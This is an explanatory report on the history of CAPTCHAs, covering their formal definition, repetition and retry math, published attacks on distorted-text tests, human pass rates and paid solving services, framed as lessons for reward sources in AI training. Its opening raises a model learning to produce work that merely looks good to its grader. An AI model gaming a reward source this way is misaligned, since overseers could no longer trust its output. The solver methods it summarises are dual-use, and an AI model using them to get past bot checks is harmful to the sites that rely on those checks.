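# The CAPTCHA arms race and what it implies for reward sources in AI training

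## What a CAPTCHA tests and when it can work (1996–2003)

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades. Most people can pass it, and its designers hope that current programs cannot. Websites put CAPTCHAs in front of sign-up forms, polls and comment boxes to keep out automated programs, or bots. The classic kind shows a few warped letters for the visitor to type. Engineers built the first CAPTCHAs in the late 1990s, and designers have kept replacing them as programs have become able to pass one kind after another.

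People who train AI models have a similar problem. During training, a reward source (a human rater, another model or a piece of code) scores what the model produces, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. The reward source has to distinguish good work from work that merely looks good, while the model keeps improving. Whether the history of CAPTCHAs offers any lessons for AI training depends on what a CAPTCHA needs in order to work, and its inventors were unusually explicit about that.

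### The abuse and the first filters

AltaVista, a popular search engine of the 1990s, let anyone add a web address to its index through a form. It ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Robinson (2002) reports in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* that some site owners therefore made thousands of pages linking to their own sites and wrote programs to submit them all. According to the trade site Search Engine Watch, AltaVista found that the vast majority of automated submissions were for low-quality pages.

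In 1997 Andrei Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment, the company behind AltaVista, put a test in front of the form. According to Baird and Popat's *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (2002), the server picked letters at random, gave each one a random typeface, rotated and scaled it, and sometimes added background clutter. People could read the result, but optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns pictures of text into text, could not. *The Surprising Secrets Behind Those CAPTCHA Images* reports that the team chose its distortions by reversing the office scanner manual's instructions for making text easier for software to read.

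Broder told Baird and Popat in January 2002 that the filter had cut spam submissions by over 95%. That is the company's own figure, and the filter probably faced little more than off-the-shelf OCR. The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik looked over the early tests and judged AltaVista's the easiest to break. Evidently, a weak test can work well as long as nobody finds it worth breaking.

Online polls had the same problem. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked readers which university had the best graduate school in computer science, and recorded voters' IP addresses (the network addresses of their machines) to stop anyone voting twice. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) reports that students at Carnegie Mellon got around this with programs that voted for their school thousands of times, and that students at MIT had their own program running the next day. MIT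 finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

Several people thought of a remedy at about the same time. The cryptographer Moni Naor set it out first, in an unpublished manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*, which some writers date to 1996 and others to 1997. It proposed that a web service answer a request only after the user solves a problem that is easy for people but that the best programs known fail a non-negligible share of the time. Naor called this a "Turing Test" but gave no working test. The name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a human judge question a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which.

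Two groups independently developed working CAPTCHAs in 1997. The first was Broder, Mark Lillibridge, Martín Abadi and Krishna Bharat, who filed for a patent in 1998, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. They mention a forerunner, a 1996 election poll by Digital that required visitors to click on an American flag at a random spot on the screen before giving an opinion. The second was Eran Reshef, Gili Raanan and Eilon Solan. Their patent application, *Method and system for discriminating a human action from a computerized action*, covers almost any "human ability challenge" with distorted content, and lists usable human skills ranging from picking letters out of noise to understanding natural language.

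In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist of Yahoo, told Carnegie Mellon's computer science faculty about bots that advertised in Yahoo's chat rooms and programs that opened free email accounts by the hundred to send spam. In response, Manuel Blum, his student Luis von Ahn and their colleagues designed a family of puzzles. One of them, Gimpy, showed seven distorted, overlapping words from an 850-word dictionary, and the visitor had to type any three. Yahoo adopted a one-word version because Manber feared that the full puzzle would drive away customers. The group called such tests CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart".

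### The definition

A program can grade a CAPTCHA it cannot pass because it starts from the answer. It picks a word, distorts a picture of it, and keeps the word, so it can check replies without being able to read. It never has to undo the distortion, which is much harder than creating it. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, 2008) calls such puzzles "weakly verifiable", meaning that the puzzle's maker can easily check an answer but its recipient may not be able to.

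This also limits what can serve as a CAPTCHA. Von Ahn's group wanted one made of prose, for people who can neither see nor hear well, but could not build it. A test could have users judge whether a paragraph makes sense, but a program would have to write both the sensible and the senseless paragraphs. Programs were about as bad at writing sensible text as at recognising it, so the program giving the test had no advantage over a program taking it.

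In this report, a challenge is one puzzle. A solver is a program, paid person or AI agent that answers challenges for an attacker. The human–machine gap is the difference between people's pass rate and that of the best available program.

The 2003 paper, by von Ahn, Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford, turns all this into a definition in several steps. Let V be the test and A whoever takes it. The *success* of A over V is the probability that V accepts:

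Succ(A, V) = Pr[⟨A, V⟩ = accept]

where the probability runs over the random choices of both. A may know exactly how V works, except for the random numbers that V draws during this visit.

A test is *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β. The only way to establish this is to give the test to people and measure how often they pass. The result will also vary between groups, since colour-blind people may do badly on a test that depends on colour.

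An *AI problem* is a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over S, and f gives the right answer to each instance. Some fraction of people must be able to solve the problem. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it takes time at most τ on any instance and answers correctly with probability at least δ. The problem is *(δ, τ)-hard* if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.

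Finally, V is an *(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA* if it is (α, β)-human executable and if any program with success greater than η over V could be used as a component of a (δ, τ) solution to some (δ, τ)-hard AI problem. For example, if α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, then at least 95% of people pass more than 90% of the time, and any program that passes more than 10% of the time could be used to build a solution to a problem that AI researchers consider out of reach.

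That last clause is a reduction, the standard tool of cryptography. Cryptographers show that a code is safe by proving that anyone who could break it could also factor enormous numbers. For distorted text the reduction is trivial, because the test is itself the AI problem of recovering the word from the picture. The reduction takes more work for MATCHA, the paper's other construction, which shows two pictures and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. A program that is good at this can be used to identify any distorted picture by comparing it with every original in the database and choosing at random among the reported matches.

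The resulting guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the database holds N pictures and the program has success η over MATCHA, the identifier is right with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). With 1,000 pictures and a program that passes 99% of the time, this lower bound is about 4.7%. That is almost 50 times better than blind guessing, but few people would call the identification problem solved.

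The P in CAPTCHA stands for "public", which means the code must be open and security may not depend on a secret database. The group's example of a test that fails this requirement is one that uses a secret book and asks whether paragraphs from it make sense. An attacker who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI. Pix, one of the group's own puzzles, also broke the rule. It showed pictures of an object and asked for the object's name, and because the labelled pictures came from a database, a program could look them up. The group fixed this by randomly distorting each picture after drawing it from the database. Blum also gave Robinson two practical reasons for openness: an attacker can break into the machine that holds a secret database, and even normal use of the test reveals some of the database's contents.

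"Hard" is a much weaker claim here than elsewhere in computer science because no theorem supports it. Under the definition, a problem is hard if the people who work on it agree that it is, and von Ahn and colleagues point out that many of those people expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. Blum was one of them, and told Robinson that he did not believe there was anything intellectual that people could do and computers could not. The group's earlier wish list, which Baird and Popat reproduce, had included resistance to attack for many years even with the algorithm published. The 2003 definition drops that requirement and refers only to *current* programs, so a test can stop being a CAPTCHA when programs improve, even if the test itself hasn't changed.

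Baird, with Allison Coates and Richard Fateman of Berkeley, measured the gap between human and machine reading with a test called PessimalPrint, which imitates bad printing and scanning. They tried a range of distortions on ten graduate students and three commercial OCR systems, and found settings at which the students could always read the word and the software never could. Baird and Popat thought the gap was wide and closing only slowly. The experiment supports "wide" for OCR products built to read ordinary documents. But it doesn't show how well a program written for this one test would do, and the definition covers any program.

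### Who wins when a test breaks

Von Ahn and his colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is worth building even if it may be broken. Either it stands and can tell people from computers, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They contrasted this with factoring, where a fast method would be useful mainly for breaking codes. "We want people to break our Captchas," von Ahn told Robinson. Hopper mentioned scanning the whole Library of Congress and making better hearing aids as possible benefits.

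The two wins go to different people, though. While the test holds, the website benefits, but its visitors lose time, and blind visitors lose access if the test is visual. When the test is broken, AI research benefits and bots can sign up for the website again. A computer science department could count either outcome as a win, but Yahoo benefited only while the test held.

The second win is not automatic either. Whoever breaks the test must publish the method, and a spammer with a working solver has good reason to keep it secret. The method must also be useful for something else, which Malik doubted. He thought that writing a dedicated program for each puzzle was probably feasible but would be wasted effort, because a small change to the puzzle would defeat the program. Von Ahn and colleagues partly agreed. Malik and Greg Mori had by then written a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80%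 of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as progress in reading text generally, but admitted that nobody had proved that a program that passes Yahoo's test can read text under other distortions. Breaking a CAPTCHA solves a problem by definition, but whether that problem is worth solving depends on how broadly the designer stated it.

The argument leaves out the possibility that spammers pay people to solve the challenges. Spam then continues even though no program has passed the test and no AI problem has been solved. This already appeared to be happening at Yahoo, where account abuse kept rising after the company installed its CAPTCHA. Manber could not tell whether the abusers were solving the challenges by machine or getting around them, but at least some companies seemed to be paying people to open accounts for hours a day. He said Yahoo's real problem was "how to tell that somebody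 is the same person", which a CAPTCHA does not attempt to do.

### Repetition, and what free retries do to it

If an attacker can factor 1024-bit numbers, a cryptographer can switch to 2048-bit numbers. Key length is a *security parameter*, meaning that increasing it makes the attacker's work vastly harder and the user's work only slightly harder. Von Ahn and colleagues warned that AI problems have no such parameter. More distortion makes a CAPTCHA harder for people too, and no theory predicts how much harder it will be for the next program.

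One consolation they offered is that a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the minute or so in which someone answers it. An encrypted letter may need to stay secret for decades, even from programs nobody has written yet, but a new CAPTCHA solver can't add fake votes to last year's poll. So the site can refresh the test, meaning replace it with one based on a different problem, for as long as it can find problems that people still solve better than programs do.

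The other method is repetition. If the best program passes one challenge in ten, requiring two passes in a row reduces its success rate to one in a hundred. The paper gives this example but leaves out the effect on people. Someone who passes 90% of the time gets through two in a row only 81% of the time. A test can avoid this by allowing some mistakes, for example by giving three challenges and accepting anyone who passes at least two. For a pass rate p per challenge, the chance of being accepted is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 97.2% at p = 0.9 and 2.8% at p = 0.1. People are rejected less often and programs are accepted less often than with a single challenge. The paper's term for this is gap amplification.

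| Rule | Person who passes 90% of challenges | Program that passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One challenge | 90% | 10% |
| Two out of two | 81% | 1% |
| At least two out of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| At least three out of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| At least one out of five | 99.999% | 41% |

For any gap β − η greater than zero and any error rate ε, some number of rounds m brings both errors below ε. This number grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) / (β − η)², so halving the gap quadruples the rounds needed. Suppose the gap is 0.05 and the site accepts anyone whose share of correct answers is above the midpoint between the two pass rates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent trials strays from its expected value, guarantees errors of at most 5% once m reaches 2 ln(1/ε) / (β − η)², or about 2,400 rounds. At ten seconds each, that takes more than six and a half hours.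 The bound is a worst case, and a direct estimate for people at 0.95 and programs at 0.90 gives roughly 300 rounds, but opening an email account would still take about 50 minutes.

Repeating the test cannot separate people from programs if both pass equally often. Their scores over any number of rounds follow the same distribution, so every threshold lets in the same share of each. If programs are better than people, repetition works in the programs' favour. For example, if people pass a round with probability 0.8 and programs with probability 0.95, the two-out-of-three rule turns away about 10% of the people and under 1% of the programs.

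Repetition also doesn't help people whose success rate is below the threshold. The fraction α in the definition stays the same however many rounds there are, and a visitor with poor eyesight who passes 30% of single challenges passes at least two out of three only 22% of the time.

All this assumes that the challenges come one after another, each with fresh randomness. Showing them all at once would be quicker, but it is harder to prove that the gap between people and programs still widens, because a solver that sees every puzzle together might exploit the combination, as can happen in some other kinds of protocol. Earlier theorems had shown only that a program's chance of getting *every* answer right falls as the number of puzzles grows. People's chance falls too, so this did not establish that the gap widens. Impagliazzo and colleagues gave the first proof that it does, under a rule that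 allows some mistakes, but their guarantee is too loose to guide the design of a web form. For a program that gets 90% of single puzzles wrong, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that it will get at least 45% wrong only when about 1,500 puzzles are shown at once. Jutla, who later worked on the same problem, called the constants "rather weak".

The last row of the table is the one that resembles many real websites. A visitor who fails a challenge usually gets another. In the paper's terms this is repetition too, with the threshold at its lowest: one pass, out of however many tries, is enough. It amplifies in the wrong direction. Take a solver whose *challenge accuracy*, the share of single puzzles it answers correctly, is 43.5%. It sounds like a program that fails more often than not. But the chance that it fails five independent tries in a row is 0.565⁵, or about 5.8%, so its *session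 success*, the share of visits that end in a pass after any retries, is about 94%. The two numbers describe the same solver, and a site that looks only at the first will think itself far safer than it is. (Real tries are not quite independent: a solver may be hopeless at one type of puzzle, and a site may change the puzzle after a failure.)

Lillibridge and colleagues anticipated this in 1998. Their patent includes a version in which the server counts the wrong guesses at each riddle and refuses service after too many. This version needs more memory than their basic design, which let the server discard each riddle as soon as it had sent it. A limit on guesses per riddle also does not stop a solver from requesting a new riddle. To limit the tries per visitor, the site has to recognise returning visitors, which was the problem Manber faced.

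## Distorted text against purpose-built solvers (2003–2010)

For most of the 2000s, the usual CAPTCHA was a picture of distorted text. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) explain why in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, which uses Microsoft's preferred name for CAPTCHAs. People learn to read as children, so the task needs almost no instructions. Every character has its own key, and eight keystrokes allow over a trillion answers, too many to guess. A desktop computer of the time could draw more than 300 such challenges a second.

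### Drawing a challenge and undoing it

The program that draws a challenge first chooses the characters. It can take a word from a dictionary, as Yahoo's first test did. It can also make up a pronounceable non-word, as Google and Ticketmaster seem to have done, or pick letters and digits at random. Words are easier to type, but they give a solver a short list of possible answers. Yahoo's list had 561 words, so even blind guessing would succeed about once in 561 tries.

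The program then shifts, tilts and resizes each character, which makes the text only slightly harder for people or software to read. Warping has a greater effect. *Global* warp bends and stretches whole characters so that they no longer match a stored template, and *local* warp ripples the strokes so that a solver can't rely on their thickness. The program can also add arcs as clutter. Arcs in the colour of the text join neighbouring characters, and arcs in the background colour cut characters into pieces. The designer can also push the characters together until they touch.

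A typical solver of the period reversed these steps. It removed colour, texture and stray lines from the image, cut what was left into single characters, which researchers call *segmentation*, and then recognised each character. If the site took its words from a dictionary, the solver could then choose the word that fitted best. Later solvers did without segmentation, but until about 2010 most of the contest was over that step.

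### Matching shapes through clutter

Von Ahn's group had welcomed the attack on Yahoo's test, and Mori and Malik's *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) described it in full. The paper covered both EZ-Gimpy, the one-word test that Yahoo used, and the original Gimpy.

Their method compares outlines. Take a point p on the outline of a letter and divide the area around it into bins, small ones nearby and larger ones further off. For each bin k, count the other outline points that fall into it:

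h(k) = number of outline points q ≠ p such that q − p lies in bin k

This set of counts is the *shape context* of p, a rough description of the whole letter as seen from that point. Mori and Malik also recorded the outline's direction in each bin. Their program stored about 2,600 such descriptions, taken from clean pictures of the 26 letters. It then sampled 30 to 50 points in a challenge and used each one as a vote for a letter at a particular place.

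The voting left a few letter guesses scattered over the picture. The program linked guesses that could follow one another from left to right, and discarded every dictionary word containing a three-letter sequence that the linked guesses could not form. It compared the few remaining words with the picture by measuring how far it had to bend each undistorted letter to fit. This found the right word in 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images, or 83%. A second version, which looked for whole words instead of letters, found the right word in 176, or 92%.

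The clutter spoiled many of the sampled points, but the program scored each letter only on its best-matching points, so a point on a stray line usually did not count. The program gave more weight to matches distinctive of one letter. It also sampled near changes of texture, where letters were likely to be, so few points fell on the patterned background. The dictionary then removed most of the remaining mistakes.

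Gimpy was harder because its words overlapped in pairs, so each word was cluttered by another word's letters. Mori and Malik found single letters cut from these images almost impossible to read, even by eye. Their program looked for the first or last two letters of a word, which narrowed a 411-word dictionary to about 20 candidates. It then guessed one word of the pair, erased that word's outline and searched for the other. It named three correct words in 8 of 24 images (33%), but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 53%.

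This was close to the second win von Ahn's group had hoped for. Mori and Malik had not built the method for CAPTCHAs, and their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists finding people in photographs and recognising three-dimensional objects among its other uses.

A year later, Moy, Jones and colleagues raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% by comparing each challenge with a template of every word in the dictionary (*Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, 2004). They also attacked Gimpy-r, which showed four random letters from a set of 19. That makes 130,321 combinations, too many to compare one by one, so their program had to read each letter separately. It solved 78% of the 736 challenges that von Ahn supplied for a blind test.

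### How errors compound

Reading letter by letter has a cost, which Moy and colleagues pointed out: to get four letters right 80% of the time, a program must get each one right about 95% of the time. More generally, suppose a solver separates the characters correctly with probability s and then reads each of n characters correctly with probability r. If the errors are independent, its challenge accuracy is

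s × rⁿ

A program that separates the characters perfectly and reads each one correctly with probability r = 0.95 solves an eight-character challenge (n = 8) with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so it fails about a third of the time. By the same formula, a person who reads 99% of characters correctly passes about 92% of such challenges.

In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), the Microsoft researchers Chellapilla and Simard used this formula to assess six CAPTCHAs from real websites. For each type, they had 2,500 challenges labelled by hand and wrote a simple program to separate the characters. To read the separated characters, they trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples which small visual patterns distinguish one character from another. They used no dictionaries, so the figures for Yahoo's first test understate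 what an attacker could have done.

| CAPTCHA | Characters separated correctly | Each character read correctly | Average length | Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
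| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

Reading rates per character vary little, from 82% to 96%, while separation rates range from 10% to 95%. This supports Chellapilla and Simard's conclusion that the stronger tests were strong because their characters were hard to separate. They also wrote that most of the errors on Mailblocks came from separation, but this appears to conflict with their own figures. Separation failed on 11% of the challenges, whereas the program would misread at least one of the seven characters in about 25% of the rest, because even a small error rate per character adds up over a long string.

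### Why 5% counts as broken

Chellapilla and Simard wanted programs to pass fewer than one try in 10,000 (0.01%), while people passed more than 80% of the time. They based the limit for programs on the cost of an automated try relative to the cost of paying a person to solve the challenge. A test that stops 95% of automated tries falls far short of this limit, though a site might be pleased with it. Although a failed try takes a human visitor several seconds and some patience, it costs a program's operator almost nothing.

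If a program needs a tenth of a second per try and the site doesn't limit tries, it can make 864,000 tries a day. It would open about 42,000 accounts a day at a challenge accuracy of 4.9%, 8,640 at 1%, and 86 at 0.01%. By the 0.01% standard, all six tests had failed badly. So had any test with a 561-word dictionary, because blind guessing alone would succeed about 18 times as often as the standard allows.

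### Reading single characters

*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) tested how much protection distorting individual characters still gave if separating them was the hard part. The researchers showed single characters, each in its own box, to 44 employees of a large software company and to a neural network. In seven experiments, they increased one kind of warp or clutter at a time until some characters were unreadable.

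The network matched or beat the people in all seven. Both were nearly perfect with mild distortion. Under the strongest local warp, the network still read over 96% of characters, while people began to do poorly at a weaker setting. Thick arcs drawn across the characters hurt both because they covered so much of each letter, but they hurt people more.

The comparison favored the network, which had trained on 90,000 examples of each setting, all in one typeface, while the people had no practice. But websites face the same imbalance. An attacker can train a program on a site's own challenges (1,600 labelled ones were enough in the 2004 study), while most visitors have no training. Under heavy distortion, the human–machine gap for single characters therefore favored machines, and more distortion widened it.

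Separation looked much more promising. A solver that hasn't located the characters has to run its recogniser over the whole picture, and the recogniser will report characters that aren't there. Training it not to do this is hard because non-characters are too varied to sample. The solver must then choose among the candidates, and there are 125,970 ways to choose eight characters from 20 candidates.

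### Arcs as false characters

Microsoft built its next test for Hotmail around this idea. It scattered arcs, some as thick as the letters' strokes, among eight characters so that a recogniser would mistake the arcs for characters. When Chellapilla and Simard ran their own network on such an image, it detected between one and four false characters for every real one. There are then between 12,870 and 10.5 million ways to choose eight characters from the candidates.

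These odds assume that the solver chooses at random, which no well-designed solver would do. Chellapilla and Simard described a better solver, which would weigh each combination by the network's confidence, but they had no results for it. So the case for the new design rested on the failure of the earlier attacks and on a general belief that separation is hard.

The evidence that people could read the distorted text was also weaker than it looked. Chellapilla and colleagues tried two versions on 38 employees and reported accuracies above 91% and 89%, but these were percentages of characters, not whole challenges. If errors were independent, 91% accuracy per character would mean passing only 47% of eight-character challenges. Errors probably cluster in the worst pictures, so the real pass rate would be higher, but still short of the roughly 90% the researchers wanted.

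Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad of Newcastle University broke Microsoft's CAPTCHA design in the summer of 2007. They told Microsoft that September and, at its request, kept the work confidential until April 2008. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008) describes their program, which they developed on 100 challenges and tested on 500 new ones. The program correctly separated the characters in 92% of the new challenges and took about 80 milliseconds per challenge on an ordinary desktop computer.

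The program distinguished arcs from letters by features that were easy to measure, without searching through combinations. An arc usually contained less ink than a letter and lay nearer the edge of the picture, and it never enclosed a space as an A or an 8 does. Every challenge had exactly eight characters, so the program could look for eight pieces. Where letters stayed joined, cutting the shape into equal widths often separated them.

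From this, Yan and El Ahmad estimated that a complete solver would pass about 61% of challenges (0.92 × 0.95⁸). They had not built the recognition step and took the 95% accuracy per character from Microsoft's own studies. They considered the estimate cautious because the characters on the live site were less distorted than those in the studies. At 98% per character, the solver would pass 78%. Both rates are thousands of times the design limit of 0.01%, which *Captcha Robustness* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2011) still called a commonly accepted goal.

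Unlike Mori and Malik's work, this attack contributed little to AI. It only found letters among Microsoft's arcs, and separating the letters of ordinary handwriting remained as hard as before. The CAPTCHA's designers had good reason to think that separating letters is hard in general, but their program produced only a narrow set of cases that turned out to be easy.

### Letters that touch

Yahoo made characters hard to separate by running lines through and between them, and Google did it by crowding them together. Yan and El Ahmad used a variant of their program to separate the characters in 77% of Yahoo's challenges, for an estimated solve rate of about 60%. In March 2008 Yahoo switched to a more tightly packed test, and they separated 33% of those challenges, for an estimated solve rate of 26%. They separated 12% of Google's challenges, for an estimated solve rate of 8.7%. The program succeeded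 only on Google challenges that still had gaps between the letters, and Google seems to have closed those gaps before the paper appeared.

Yan and El Ahmad therefore thought crowding the most promising defence. But letters that touch can look like other letters. For example, "cl" can look like "d", "rn" like "m" and "vv" like "w". They found such ambiguous characters in 6% of Google's challenges in 2007 and in about 10% of Yahoo's new ones. Even a careful person may have to guess the answer to these challenges.

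In February 2008 a security firm analysed a bot that was opening Microsoft email accounts and passing 30–35% of the CAPTCHAs. The bot sent each picture to a remote server, which returned an answer. Yan and El Ahmad could not tell whether a program or cheap labour was producing the answers.

### What the distortion cost people

Chellapilla and colleagues tested how distortion affects human readers by increasing one kind at a time and asking employees to read eight-character strings. Shifting, tilting and resizing made almost no difference. Global warp did little harm until about two thirds of the way through the tested range, after which accuracy fell sharply. People read over 80% of characters correctly with 45 thick background arcs, but under 25% with 54. The exact thresholds are uncertain because everyone saw the same single image at each level, and most participants had university degrees.

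In *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*, Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) measured how well people solved CAPTCHAs in actual use. They collected challenges from 13 image and eight audio CAPTCHAs, and obtained more than 318,000 answers from a solving service and from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three people answered each challenge, and all three agreed on only 71% of the image challenges.

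Because the researchers did not know the correct answers, they estimated accuracy from how often three answers to the same CAPTCHA agreed. If all three matched, they counted three as correct; if only two matched, they counted two; and if none matched, they counted one. They called this estimate optimistic. It averaged 87% for Mechanical Turk workers on image CAPTCHAs. They also calculated the expected time to pass when each failure brings a new challenge. If one try takes t seconds and succeeds with probability a, the expected time is t + t(1 − a) + t(1 − a)² + …, which equals t/a.

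| Image CAPTCHA | All three people agreed | Estimated accuracy | Expected time to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 93% | 98% | 6.9 s |
| eBay | 82% | 93% | 7.8 s |
| Google | 67% | 86% | 11.3 s |
| Microsoft | 53% | 80% | 16.3 s |
| Mail.ru | 35% | 70% | 18.3 s |

Authorize.net, a payment service, lightly speckled its characters with grey dots. Mail.ru, a Russian email provider, covered the background with hundreds of outlines of other letters and numbers. By this time Microsoft had replaced its arcs with squeezed, touching characters, and people did worse on its test than on most of the others. This comparison fits the controlled experiments, but it can't show by itself how much of the difficulty came from distortion, because the 13 tests also differ in many other ways, including length and choice of characters.

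The study may underestimate how often ordinary visitors succeed. eBay recorded a 98.5% success rate on nearly 14 million challenges in one week of 2009, compared with 93% in the study. Bursztein and colleagues suggest that eBay's customers often skipped the hardest challenges by asking for a new picture.

The tests were harder for some visitors than for others. Native English speakers were up to 30% faster on tests that used real or made-up English words, so using such words helped these visitors as well as solvers with dictionaries. Audio challenges, the usual alternative for people who cannot see the picture, were much harder than images. All three listeners agreed on only 31% of them, and estimated accuracy was 52%. On Google's audio test, accuracy was 35% and the expected time to pass was about 100 seconds.

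## Paid human solvers and the price of a pass (2006 to the present)

Some of the answers that Bursztein and colleagues analysed came from people who solve CAPTCHAs for a living. They work for *solving services*, businesses that sell CAPTCHA answers produced by low-paid workers, software or both. In September 2006 the security company Symantec described an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver. Bidders had offered to do the work for about one cent per puzzle. By 2010 anyone could buy a thousand answers from a website for a dollar or two.

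The fullest study of the trade is still *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They bought answers from eight services, signed up as workers with the suppliers of two of those services, and interviewed the owner of a successful service, whom they call Mr. E.

### How an answer travels

Motoyama and colleagues trace one sign-up. A program that opens Gmail accounts in bulk fills in Google's form and reaches a CAPTCHA. It sends the picture to DeCaptcher, a retail service that charges the program's user $2 per thousand answers. DeCaptcher puts the picture in a queue at PixProfit, a partner website where workers log in. PixProfit shows it to a worker, who types the letters and earns $1 per thousand answers. The answer returns through PixProfit and DeCaptcher to the program, which enters it in the form.

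All this has to happen before the challenge expires, but shortening the time limit isn't an easy defence. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the study, explained why in a reply to a reader of Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about cybercrime. Suppose ordinary visitors take 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A 30-second limit then turns away about one visitor in 700. Paid workers are at least as fast, so the site could catch them only by the extra time it takes to send the picture abroad. A round trip between the American West Coast and China takes about a fifth of a second, which is far less than the variation among ordinary visitors.

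Spammers have had other sites' CAPTCHAs solved for free by showing them to people who want to see pornography. The story is popular, but Savage found no sign of the practice at any significant scale, because the visits are worth more when sold as traffic. At $1 per thousand, a million solved challenges are worth $1,000. The owner of a pornographic site could sell the same million visits to other sites for $2,000 or more, without annoying the visitors.

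### What eight services delivered

Starting in autumn 2009, Motoyama and colleagues sent the services a challenge every five minutes for up to about four months. The challenges came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, which supplied CAPTCHAs to many other sites. They treated the services' most common answer to each challenge as the correct one. When they checked about a thousand challenges by hand, this method failed on about 8% of them, so the accuracy figures could be a few points off.

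At seven of the eight services, 86–89% of answers were correct, and at the eighth, about 80% were. The median response took 14 seconds, and three quarters of responses arrived within 20. Accuracy depended heavily on the puzzle. The median error rate was 5% on PayPal's puzzles and 57% on those from Youku, a Chinese video site. The workers may never have seen Youku's puzzles before.

Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand, but paying more brought little improvement. The $20 service, ImageToText, had an error rate of 11.3% and a median response time of 9.4 seconds. One of the $1 services had an error rate of 12.4% and a median response time of 9.6 seconds, although the researchers were bidding $2 there to get priority. ImageToText was the better buy only for customers who needed answers within about eight seconds. Such customers effectively pay the list price divided by the share of answers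 that are both correct and on time. At $2 per thousand, with 70% of answers usable, they would pay $2.86 per thousand passes.

The researchers measured capacity by sending bursts of challenges until a service began refusing them. Two services reached 14–15 answers a second. The largest solved between 27 and 41 a second and still refused very few, so its limit was probably higher. If a worker needs 10–13 seconds per puzzle, solving 41 a second takes more than 400 people working at once. Motoyama and colleagues estimated the whole industry's capacity at around a million CAPTCHAs a day.

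Wages fell quickly because anyone who could copy Latin letters could do the job. Advertisements offered up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007, about $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, when some workers earned as little as $0.50. Meanwhile, employers had shifted their hiring from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. One job site published the monthly earnings of its 100 best-paid workers, which averaged $106 in December 2009 and $47 one month later, after the site cut its bonuses. Mr. E said that half of his revenue was profit.

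To find out where the workers were, the researchers also sent them CAPTCHAs that said "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Most workers retyped the sentence, but 1,583 replies gave a time, and 78% of those matched the time zone that covers China.

Motoyama and colleagues also tested how workers cope with an unfamiliar puzzle. They made their own version of Microsoft's Asirra, a CAPTCHA in which the visitor picks out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. They sent it to the services, with instructions in four languages, every three minutes for 12 days. Guessing would succeed about once in 4,096 tries. ImageToText's workers got 39.9% right on average, and their error rate fell over time. The next best service got 20.4%, and most of the rest stayed below 7%.

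Microsoft put Asirra, a new kind of puzzle, on one of its own sites on 8 December 2009. Less than six weeks later, on 17 January 2010, DeCaptcher began selling Asirra answers at $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Its workers got 46.5% of them right and took a median of 39 seconds, longer than they took on the usual puzzles.

### Why software was losing

In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues found that CAPTCHA-solving software was confined to a niche, even though it cost almost nothing per answer and, unlike hired workers, could run continuously. The team thought that careful websites had largely defeated such software.

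They argue that CAPTCHAs reverse the roles found in most contests over spam or malicious software, where the attacker produces new specimens and the defender has to recognise them, which is nearly always harder. With CAPTCHAs, the attacker has to recognise what the website produces. A site can change its puzzle cheaply, and some sites kept a replacement ready, whereas the attacker has to pay a skilled programmer to start again.

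The history of Xrumer, a $540 program that posts spam on message boards, fits this account. Version 5.0, released in October 2008, could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major message-board packages, usually within a second and without errors. The makers of those packages then changed their puzzles. In August 2009 Xrumer gained the ability to send puzzles to paid human solvers, and by June 2010 it could still solve the standard puzzle of only one major package on its own.

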